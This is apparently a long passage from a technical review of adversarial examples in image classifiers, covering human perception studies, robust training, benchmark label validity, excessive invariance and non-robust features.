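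When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, most answers were right. The error rate was 13.5% with the original perturbation and 8.9% with a flipped one. Some of that difference may arise because the perturbation hides useful parts of the animal. If the reference label is the one people choose when they aren't rushed, these crossings are defects in the model, and people in a hurry sometimes make the same mistake as the networks.

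Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why time helps. The brain has many feedback connections, which the networks lack, and these may correct the first impression. Alternatively, people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that attacks on networks without feedback cannot find.

### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested for an effect with no time limit and much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness levels. In one experiment, 389 people compared two copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette. The attack had pushed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked to choose the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks, and the copy that looked more like a truck in others. Someone who preferred the cleaner picture would choose the same copy both times, so that preference could not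 produce the predicted pattern.

People chose the predicted copy about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation, but even at two levels people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time.

If people guess whenever they notice nothing, a score of 52% means that they noticed something on only 4% of trials. The same calculation gives 71% for the network. This model is crude, because a slight leaning toward the correct answer on every trial would produce the same score, but it shows how large the gap is between people and the network.

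People can choose the more catlike omelette without seeing a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to label single altered pictures, the participants made few errors, even with perturbations of 16 levels. So the perturbation biased a forced choice without changing what people saw in the picture, and the reference label stayed the same. Still, the bias is hard to explain if the perturbations of standard networks are meaningless noise. They seem to contain a trace of the new class that is much too faint to justify the new label, as with the digits of Lyu and colleagues.

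The network's design also matters. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the picture, with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly. Both were about 86% accurate on ImageNet. When people compared pictures perturbed using each network, they more often chose the self-attention network's picture as looking like the target class. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and people tended to choose pictures whose perturbations had stronger edges.

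Other experiments asked people to work out which label a network had given to an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found reliable agreement for many kinds of adversarial images, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell almost to chance once they controlled for how the images and label options were chosen. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Even a correct guess is weak evidence about the reference label, because someone can guess that a network would call a yellow and black pattern a "school bus" without seeing a bus in it.

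### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects with adversarially trained networks. They used photographs of nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. They computed the perturbations with each of four guide networks, all versions of ResNet-50. One was a standard network, and the other three were adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

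The study tested 119 people online. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no interrupting pattern afterwards, and then chose one of the nine categories. The researchers corrected the results for careless answers, using trials in which people only had to recognise a blue circle or triangle.

One set of perturbations was designed to change the guide network's answer from the correct category to any other. When the perturbation budget was 30 and the guide had been adversarially trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Perturbations of the same size made with the standard network had almost no effect on people. Varying how long the pictures were shown, from 100 to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

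The other set targeted a particular new category. At a budget of 30, people named the target category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Mixing in some of a real photograph from the target category, up to the same budget, hardly changed people's answers, so the guides' changes were far more efficient than blending in a real image.

The attack also worked from other starting points. People named the target 51% of the time when the starting pictures showed the same nine categories but came from a different source, 55% of the time for arbitrary pictures from the internet, and 70% of the time for random noise. When the attack aimed at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, the guide often produced a recognisable picture that combined features of both.

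Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one category to another "wormholes". They don't claim that every picture has a wormhole to every category, or that their guides find all the wormholes that exist.

### How to read the 90% and the 60%

The 90% figure alone cannot show whether people saw a new animal or no animal at all. If a picture were unrecognisable, people guessing among the nine categories would miss the original one eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time. The targeted experiment is better evidence, because people named the target 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

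The 60% figure is an average over people and pictures, so it doesn't mean that the new label was right for 60% of the pictures. Some pictures had answers from only two people, and nobody knows how many of the pictures would pass the 70% agreement threshold of Tramèr and colleagues.

The perturbations were also much larger than minimal ones. Their budget was an L2 norm of 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Each picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Spread evenly, the full budget changes each value by 30/√150,528 = 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 of 255 brightness levels. This budget was ten times the one used to train the most effective guide, and the attack kept lowering its loss within it rather than stopping at the boundary. The 60% therefore applies to pictures well inside the target's region.

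The result depends on the direction in which the perturbation moves the picture. Size alone does not explain it, because the standard network's perturbations had the same size limit. In experiments by Elsayed and colleagues, perturbations from standard networks changed pixels by up to 32 levels, and people with enough time still mostly saw the original object.

Gaziv and colleagues compared people's answers with those of a surrogate, a second network with the same design and training as the guide but different random starting weights. This is fairer than comparing people with the guide itself, because the attack can use the guide's gradients but not those of the surrogate or a human brain. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as the surrogate's.

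If a norm of 10 changed half of the surrogate's labels, people would change half of theirs at a norm of about 20. Between those norms, the network has relabelled many pictures that people have not, and all of those crossings are model defects. The guide presumably changes its label even earlier than the surrogate, since the attack was designed for it. As a perturbation grows, the network may therefore be wrong over a wide range of norms before its new label becomes correct.

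### Recognisable patterns in standard networks

Perturbations made to attack a standard network usually look like static. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that these perturbations contained a recognisable pattern. They took 200 ImageNet pictures from 20 classes and attacked 270 networks with each one. They repeated every attack ten times, adding slightly different random noise to the picture each time, then averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each picture.

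The averages often looked like the object in the original photograph. For one of the attacks, groups of 12 people looked at the averaged perturbations alone and matched each to one of the 20 classes. They chose the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. VGG-16, a network that was not among the 270, identified the class of 5.5% of the single perturbations and 56% of the averaged ones. The researchers did not show people the single perturbations.

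These people named the old class rather than the new one. Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. The perturbation is a kind of negative of the object, and it lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object. In their example, subtracting a frog-shaped pattern from a photograph of a tree frog made a network classify it as "African chameleon" with 81% confidence. The pattern explains why the network no longer classified the photograph as a frog, but it gives a person little reason to call it a chameleon. A perturbation can therefore contain a recognisable feature and still produce a wrong label.

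Targeted attacks sometimes added features of the new class. When the researchers pushed a Siamese cat towards "tiger", the averaged perturbation turned its fur orange and strengthened its stripes. A hen pushed towards "cock" grew a larger, redder crest. This worked only for closely related classes. There are many ways to make a car more like a snake, so the perturbations from different networks tended to cancel out when averaged. The researchers judged the tiger and cock images themselves.

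### What averaging adds

Let vᵢ be the perturbation from network i, and suppose that it is the sum of a pattern s that all N networks share and a remainder nᵢ that differs from one network to the next. The average is

$$\bar v = s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i.$$

If the remainders are independent, averaging over N networks shrinks them by a factor of √N, which is about 16 for 270 networks, but leaves the shared pattern s at full strength. The recognisable pattern must therefore have been present in the single perturbations, at least on average, though it may have been a very small part of them. If each perturbation has length 1 and the shared pattern has length 0.1, the pattern accounts for only 1% of the squared length of a typical perturbation.

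Menn and colleagues then tested how well the averaged perturbations fool networks. They rescaled every perturbation to change each pixel value by 0.02, up or down, and measured the average accuracy of four test networks. For the last two rows, they kept only the part of the averaged perturbation that covered the object or the background. Those rows give ranges across three attack methods, and the two rows above them give results for one of the three.

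| Perturbation added to the picture | Accuracy of the test networks |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| From a single network | 63.3% |
| Averaged | 13.2% |
| Averaged, object only | 32.2–37.0% |
| Averaged, background only | 60.6–69.0% |

Perturbing the object did much more damage than perturbing the background, even though the object covered less area. This is good evidence that recognisable features help a perturbation fool many networks, but it does not show that they fooled the network each single perturbation was designed for. That network may have responded mainly to the part of the perturbation that averaging removes. The network-specific perturbations of Crawford and colleagues show that this part can be enough to change a label.

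Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, averaged differently, by looking for a single perturbation that would work on many pictures with one network. One perturbation might, for example, make the network label most ostriches as zebras. The researchers argue that a perturbation for one picture reveals little about the classifier in general, because it depends so much on that picture. With changes limited to 15 brightness levels, the perturbations worked on 71% to 86% of new pictures of the original class, depending on the network. They also moved 24% to 37% of pictures of other classes to the target label, although the attack was designed to prevent this.

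Akhtar and colleagues studied what a network associates with a class by searching for one perturbation that pushed pictures of all kinds, not just those from a single class, towards the same label. Patterns resembling the target gradually appeared, such as nails for the label "nail". The researchers conclude that standard networks are closer to human perception than static-like perturbations suggest.

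The method does more than reveal what an ordinary perturbation already contains, though. It repeatedly finds the regions that most activate the network's later layers, amplifies the pattern there fivefold and removes it elsewhere. The result is good evidence that the network has learned something about the shape of a nail. An ordinary attack on one photograph need not use that knowledge, because it stops as soon as any smaller change switches the network's answer.

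### Why robust gradients resemble objects

Perturbations that fool adversarially trained networks show recognisable features of the target class without any averaging. Akhtar and colleagues credit this observation to Tsipras and colleagues. Researchers say that these networks have perceptually aligned gradients, because the gradient with respect to the pixels makes visual sense to people.

Menn and colleagues suggest that adversarial training does something similar to their averaging. It roughly penalises the length of the gradient, so it removes noise that lengthens the gradient without helping the network classify. The penalty also spreads the network's sensitivity over all the pixels that carry the same evidence. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have equal values and that their weights in a linear classifier must add up to 2. The weights could be 5 and −3, or 1 and 1. The sum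 of squares is 34 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours equal weights. Over a whole picture, this turns a speckled pattern into a smooth one in which a person may recognise a shape.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more general explanation, based on the data manifold, where natural pictures lie. At any picture on the manifold, the gradient of a class score is the sum of two parts,

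$$\nabla f = g_{\text{on}} + g_{\text{off}},$$

where the first part points along the manifold and the second at right angles to it. A network has off-manifold robustness if its output changes less when a perturbation leaves the manifold than when it stays on it. The second part is then the shorter one. If it is a tenth as long as the first, the whole gradient lies within 6° of the manifold. A small step along it then changes the picture roughly as natural variation does, for instance by altering a shape or a colour rather than adding static.

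The explanation also applies without adversarial training. Srinivas and Bordt found off-manifold robustness in networks trained with gradient penalties and in those trained with randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. They also proved that the best possible classifier for the data has this property. By contrast, the perturbations that Stutz and colleagues found for standard networks left the manifold almost at a right angle.

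A network can be too robust. Srinivas and Bordt distinguish weak robustness, robustness that matches the best possible rule, and excessive robustness. They find that the level affects both accuracy and how sensible the gradients look. Helland and VanHoudnos's all-ship network is an extreme case of excessive robustness, and Gaziv and colleagues' guides may show a milder form. The guide trained with a budget of 3 changed people's answers more effectively than the one trained with 1, while the guide trained with 10 disrupted them less for a given size of perturbation.

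However, Srinivas and Bordt measured alignment by comparing the gradients with those of generative models, which learn what natural pictures look like. They did not ask people to judge the gradients. A gradient that follows the manifold also gives only a direction, and the network can still change its label too early in that direction, as Gaziv and colleagues found. Stutz and colleagues found errors on the manifold itself.

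### Where people and robust networks disagree

Researchers can compare two networks' class boundaries more directly by making pictures on which the networks disagree and asking people which network is right. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this kind by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), which used small pictures of digits and objects. People tended to side with an adversarially trained network over a standard one, but when two adversarially trained networks disagreed, people often recognised nothing in the picture.

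Reznik and colleagues wanted pictures that people could recognise, so they didn't change pixels directly. They searched through the inputs of BigGAN, a program that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs, for a picture x that minimised

$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x).$$

This value is low only if one network is confident that the picture belongs to class A and the other is confident that it belongs to class B. The study used 1,008 pictures, made with four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and eight classes, such as lion and race car. Each picture was judged by ten of the sixty participants, who chose between A and B.

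Each network's answers matched people's on 49% to 51% of the pictures designed to make it and another network give opposite answers. The average had to be 50%, because whichever class a person chose, exactly one of the two networks had given that answer. The informative result is that no network did much better than the others. The researchers calculated that a network whose judgments matched people's would have scored about 86% to 88%.

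Other comparisons avoid this problem. Each network agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures designed to make the other three networks disagree with each other. Another 17 adversarially trained networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, compared with 81% between two people. Networks with higher robust accuracy agreed with people no more often. The study included no standard networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training increased agreement with people.

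Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of the training pictures (here, 4/255 per pixel value). The training objective does not determine where the boundary should be farther away. Their pictures are not small changes to photographs, so the disagreement concerns these distant parts of the boundary. Perturbations with a norm of 30 also go far beyond the constrained distance, but people agreed with the network much more often there. One likely reason is that Gaziv and colleagues moved pictures deep into the region of one class, while Reznik and colleagues searched for places where networks disagree.

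People also disagree with one another. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, generated nearly 20,000 images of handwritten digits at the boundaries between networks' classes. For some images, one network gave two digits the same probability, and for others, two networks gave different answers. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, kept the images looking like handwriting. After exclusions, the data contained 116,715 answers from 246 people.

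For close to 80% of the pictures, at least four in five answers named one of the two intended digits. More than half of the pictures got mixed answers, but there were only about six answers per picture, so one person disagreeing was enough to make them mixed.

The networks were poor at predicting which pictures people would disagree about. A VGG network's uncertainty had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the spread of people's answers. The correlation rose to 0.74 after Wei and colleagues trained the network further on people's answers. The generated digits often looked ambiguous to people, but people were not most uncertain at the original network's boundary. A related paper, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), applies the approach to facial expressions.

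Wei and colleagues also trained separate networks to imitate individual people, then made digits intended to look different to the two members of a pair. Among 18 participants, this raised the share of cases in which the pair disagreed by only about 3 percentage points. When two people did disagree, however, the share in which each chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points, which suggests that the reference label for such digits depends partly on who is looking.

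## When the original label is no longer right

Robust accuracy counts a network as correct on a picture only if it gives every perturbed version the original label. Tramèr and colleagues state that this assumes a perturbation within the budget never changes the true label.

If the original label no longer fits the perturbed input, the score can be wrong in either direction. A network loses a point for changing its answer even when people agree that the old label is wrong, and gains a point for keeping its old answer even when people see a new class. These are the two cases in the right-hand column of the earlier four-case table.

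### The current record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the top network is still the one Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, which labels 93.68% of clean pictures correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones. An ordinary network on the same list labels 94.78% of clean pictures correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. Progress has been slow, since the best entry from 2023 already had 71% accuracy under attack.

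A later method called MeanSparse modified the leading network and raised its AutoAttack score to 75.28%. Another attack then lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score.

On ImageNet, the budget is usually half as large. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports clean accuracy of 50% to 84% and robust accuracy of 26% to 64% at 4/255 for the robust networks it compares.

### A ceiling near 90%

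Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation could close the gap on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so they trained these networks on pictures made by generative models instead. They then fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict a network's loss on attacked test pictures. If the generated pictures were as good as real ones, one of these formulas would be

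$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but slowly: halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures. The 0.48 never shrinks.

To convert a loss L into an accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their results, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496L. With unlimited parameters and pictures, L is 0.48 and the predicted accuracy is about 90%. A second formula for the loss, which fits the low-quality pictures better, gives a limit of 0.52 and an accuracy of 87%. With pictures from one of the best generators they used, the first formula's limit rises to 0.56 and the predicted accuracy falls to 84%.

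These ceilings are long extrapolations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors current in 2024. That is at least a hundred million times the computation used for their best network. The formulas also don't show whether the remaining loss would come from the network design, the training method or the test itself.

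### What three raters saw

To examine the test itself, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team, who knew these pictures had been perturbed, labelled every one, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, labelled the attacked pictures as a fourth rater.

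The researchers called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. A single match without high confidence wasn't enough, because with ten classes some guesses will be right by chance. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid.

The 90% figure for people comes from a separate calculation. On average, the three raters gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also have been right about the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, which gives 90.46% for the full 10,000.

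The attack caused only part of the missing 9.5 points. The raters also made mistakes on the clean versions, where their accuracy was between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the reported drop of 25% is relative or in percentage points. Such errors account for about 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points. The pictures that fooled the network were evidently harder than average to begin with.

### Whether the network's new label was right

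An invalid picture has lost its old label, but the network's new label may still be wrong. The study measured this only indirectly. It called an invalid picture "deceptive" if most of the people gave it the same wrong label as the network. Deceptive pictures made up 39% of the invalid ones, and in them the perturbation seemed to have added features of a bird, deer or dog. Many of the other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

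| Network's answer under attack | Raters' verdict | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | Raters did not see these pictures | 7,371 |
| Another label | Original label still fits | 1,902 |
| Another label | Original label no longer fits, and most people chose the network's label | about 284 |
| Another label | Original label no longer fits, and most people did not choose the network's label | about 443 |

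The original label still fitted 72% of the pictures that the network got wrong, and the network's label matched people's in about 11%. Judged by people's labels, most of these errors are model defects, even for the most robust network on the leaderboard. The targeted perturbations of Gaziv and colleagues led people to choose the new label far more often, but those perturbations were much larger and were applied to much larger photographs.

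The 11% could be too low because the rule for counting a picture as valid may have missed some correct relabellings. A picture counted as valid if one person confidently chose "horse", even if the other two agreed with the network that it was a dog. The 11% could also be too high because the network mislabels about 630 of the 10,000 pictures without any attack. Those errors are among the 2,629 but are not boundary crossings, and some of the deceptive pictures may have misled both people and the network from the start.

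The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could be either a dog or a horse after the ten-step attack they use in training. The training loss still penalises the network for answering "dog". This is a real example of what Suggala and colleagues objected to in adversarial training.

### Sixteen points or twenty-six

The leading network is 26 points short of 100%, or 16 points short if the highest possible score is about 90%. When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded the 727 invalid pictures, the network had 7,371 right out of 9,273, or 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. With or without those pictures, the network is about 17 points behind the raters, so invalid pictures explain part of the gap to 100% but little of the gap to human performance.

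The 16-point gap is uncertain because three colleagues are a small and unrepresentative panel, and the estimate depends heavily on pictures they never saw. If people rejected the original label for just 5% of the 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, the human score would fall below 87% and the gap would shrink to 13 points. If the raters' mistakes on clean pictures did not count against them, the gap would grow to about 20 points.

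The attack was also designed to fool a network, not people. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures do not measure how people would do against perturbations designed to fool people. An attack on a different network would produce different pictures and probably a different human score, so 90% isn't a fixed limit for CIFAR-10. Its agreement with the scaling law is suggestive, but this compares people's answers to a particular set of pictures with the predicted performance of a network far larger than any that exists.

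Some informal evidence supports the finding that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at which the audience saw attacked pictures, chose from a limited set of classes, and agreed with the attack's target label. However, a limited choice makes agreement easier. In the experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues, people could pick the more catlike omelette without seeing a cat.

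### A minus sign that becomes a plus

Training a network to be stable can directly cause the opposite failure, a missed change. For example, a minus sign can be drawn as five white pixels in a row on a black background. Adding two white pixels above the middle one and two below it makes a plus sign. This changes four pixel values from 0 to 1, so the perturbation has an L2 norm of 2.

Suppose someone trains a network to keep its label unchanged under every perturbation of norm up to 2. If it does this for the minus sign, it must also label the plus sign a minus, so it cannot meet the requirement for both pictures if the plus sign is in the training set too. The conflict starts at a limit of 1, because a plus sign whose vertical stroke is half as bright lies at a distance of 1 from each original picture, and the network would have to give it both labels.

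A budget below 1 removes the conflict but also excludes harmless changes. For example, moving the minus sign up by one row is a change with an L2 norm of √10, or about 3.2. Any L2 budget large enough to allow this shift also allows the plus sign.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance, one aligned with human labels, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They call a measure aligned if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a measure, a classifier could label every new picture correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest example.

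### Swapping the picture and keeping the scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for a missed change of any size. To find such changes, they built an invertible network, which turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the picture. The first numbers in the list are the class scores, and only these determine the label.

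A small example uses pictures with two pixels, p and q. The network computes p + q and p − q, and classifies by the sum alone. Picture A is (0.9, 0.1), with sum 1.0 and difference 0.8. Picture B is (0.2, 0.4), with sum 0.6 and difference −0.2. Running the network backwards from A's sum and B's difference produces (0.4, 0.6). The network gives this picture the same score as A, although its second pixel is brighter than its first, as in B.

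Jacobsen and colleagues did the same with ImageNet photographs, combining the class scores of one with the ignored numbers of another. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph but had the same 1,000 class scores as the first. Their network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, so poor accuracy does not explain the result. A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152, though the scores matched only approximately. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and did not collect labels from other people.

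They blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. To show this, they added one white pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the class. Two networks learned the training set perfectly. On new digits without the extra pixel, a ResNet misclassified 74% and the invertible network 57%. They then changed the loss to penalise the invertible network if a second classifier could work out the class from the outputs not used for classification. This reduced the invertible network's error to 35%.

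Without a size limit, however, the two failures overlap. Suppose a picture looks like a bird and the network calls it a bus. The network has missed a change of class if we compare the picture with a correctly labelled photograph of a bus, but it has wrongly changed its answer if we compare the picture with a correctly labelled photograph of a bird. Tramèr and colleagues add that any digit the network misreads as an 8 would count as an invariance-based example for every genuine 8, so they counted only changes within a stated size limit.

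### Digit networks that are too stable

Tramèr and colleagues started with 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, they searched the training digits of other classes for a near match, allowing small shifts, rotations and changes of size. For the L-infinity attack, they moved every pixel's value towards that of the matching digit, as far as the limit allowed. For an attack that limits the number of changed pixels, they grouped the differences into patches and kept only the patches needed to change the class. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand for each kind of limit.

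The digits were altered without attacking a network, so they did not depend on any network's weaknesses. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. By the 70% agreement rule, the automatic method changed the label of 55% of digits when it limited the number of pixels it altered. With the L-infinity attack, it changed 21% at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Altering digits by hand at 0.4 had a success rate of 88%.

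The researchers next measured how often networks gave the new label when people did. At 0.3, a standard network agreed with people on 33% of the relabelled digits, and a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. At 0.4, the standard network agreed on 51%, and Binary-ABS, a digit network with a robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4, agreed on 8%. These percentages come from small sets of digits, but every robust network agreed with people less often than the standard one. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported this pattern.

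One certified network came with a proof that at least 87% of test digits would keep their correct original label under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as a random guess. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the original label even when the perturbation makes people read a different digit.

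A budget of 0.4 is extreme because it lets white fade to 0.6 and black brighten to 0.4. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is about a thirteenth of 0.4, so these rates are weak evidence of how often networks miss a real change there. But smaller training budgets did not remove the problem. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it missed more real changes at 0.3 than a standard network did. It had become too insensitive to changes that matter to people while remaining too sensitive to others.

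This doesn't show up as ordinary test error because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, MNIST digits are centred and tidy, so the set seldom if ever contains two digits of different classes within one perturbation budget of each other. A network can then treat everything near a 3 as a 3 without being wrong on any digit in the set. It can also rely on patterns that are robust but irrelevant to which digit was written. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, but it should be of little use for handwriting in general. When they added shifted and rotated digits to the training set, networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than a standard network.

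Larger photographs leave even more room for such changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm was invisible. A network that kept the original label under every perturbation of that norm would still classify the pineapple picture as a goldfinch.

Nobody knows how many missed changes the leading CIFAR-10 score includes, because they would be among the 7,371 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues did not show to their raters. The corrected score of 79.49% may be somewhat too high, since removing invalid pictures only from the network's failures can raise the score but not lower it.

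### Checking that labels survive

Recent work offers better ways to test the assumption. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a framework for human evaluation of adversarial pictures that have no pixel budget. If P(y | x) is the share of people who give label y to picture x, an altered picture x′ keeps its meaning when

$$\arg\max_y P(y \mid x) = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x').$$

The most common human label must stay the same. This test catches a change of class whether or not the network responds to it, but it can't detect a picture that has become much less clear and kept its most common label. For example, agreement on "horse" might drop from 95% to 40%, with the other answers scattered.

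*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) applied a blind check to pictures in educational exercises, which its researchers had perturbed to mislead AI systems that students might use to cheat. Annotators saw the clean and perturbed versions side by side in random order, without knowing which was which or what wrong answer the perturbation was meant to produce. Excluding "unsure" answers, 97.8% of judgments were that both pictures had the same content. The perturbations typically changed each pixel value by about 5% of the brightness range, which is not especially small. But annotators could use the clean picture to interpret the perturbed one. Showing raters only the perturbed picture, as Bartoldson and colleagues did at first, is a stricter test.

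*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave the model's label unchanged, and notes that earlier experiments on human perception had not covered this case. Human labels are hard to use in a benchmark because attacks produce different pictures for each network. People would have to label a new set for every network on the leaderboard, including the pictures for which the network's label did not change.

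## Predictive patterns that people do not see

In the benchmark checks, people decided whether the original label still fitted the perturbed input. The best possible rule for the data could give a different answer if perturbations contain the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed. The main evidence for these features is an experiment in which a network learned to recognise ordinary pictures from a training set where every label looked wrong to people.

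### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues count as a feature any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

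It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted perturbations, and inf is the lowest value they can produce. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above 0 but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore make its correlation with the label negative.

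In this simplified model, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and returns the sign of the total. Standard training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

Whether a feature is robust depends on the budget. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for linear features. If the feature is a weighted sum a·x divided by its standard deviation σ, then

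$$\text{robust usefulness} = \text{usefulness} - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\sigma}.$$

For an L-infinity budget, ‖a‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights. For an L2 budget, it is the length of the weight vector.

### A hundred faint clues

Suppose 100 pixels each weakly predict the class. Each pixel has a mean of 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 62% of the time. Averaging the 100 pixels keeps the same means but cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.6 toward the other class swaps the two means, and accuracy drops to 0.1%.

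By Ilyas and colleagues' definitions, the average has a usefulness of 0.95 and a robust usefulness of 0.95 − 3.16ε. It stops being robustly useful once the perturbation budget ε exceeds 0.3, and at 0.6 its robust usefulness is −0.95. With more pixels, the average can be just as accurate even if each pixel is less predictive. If 10,000 pixels have means of 0.03y, their average is also right 99.9% of the time, and a shift of 0.06 per pixel reverses it. Goh credits Tsipras and colleagues (2018) with the idea that many weak, fragile features can combine into one strong, fragile feature.

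After the shift, the 100 pixels have the same distribution they would have in the other class, so the best rule that uses only those pixels would also change its label. Suppose the picture also shows a shape that matches the class 95% of the time, independently of the pixels within each class, and that the attacker cannot alter the shape. The shape typically favours the original class by 19 to 1, but the shifted pixels favour the other class by about 66 million to 1. The best rule for the original data still switches, while a person who sees only the shape keeps the old label. As with a very strong version of the camera grain, the new label is correct if the standard is the best rule for the original data, but a model defect if the standard is the person's label.

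### Accuracy against distance to the boundary

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does to such clues when both classes are normally distributed. The classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The best rule gives the inputs the weights Σ⁻¹μ, so a direction with little noise gets a large weight even if the classes differ only slightly along it. Adversarial training with a small L2 budget keeps μ but replaces Σ with

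$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ depends on the budget. When the budget is close to zero, λ is very large and Σ_r is almost equal to Σ. As λ shrinks, the classifier acts as if every direction had extra noise, and the directions with the least real noise lose the most weight.

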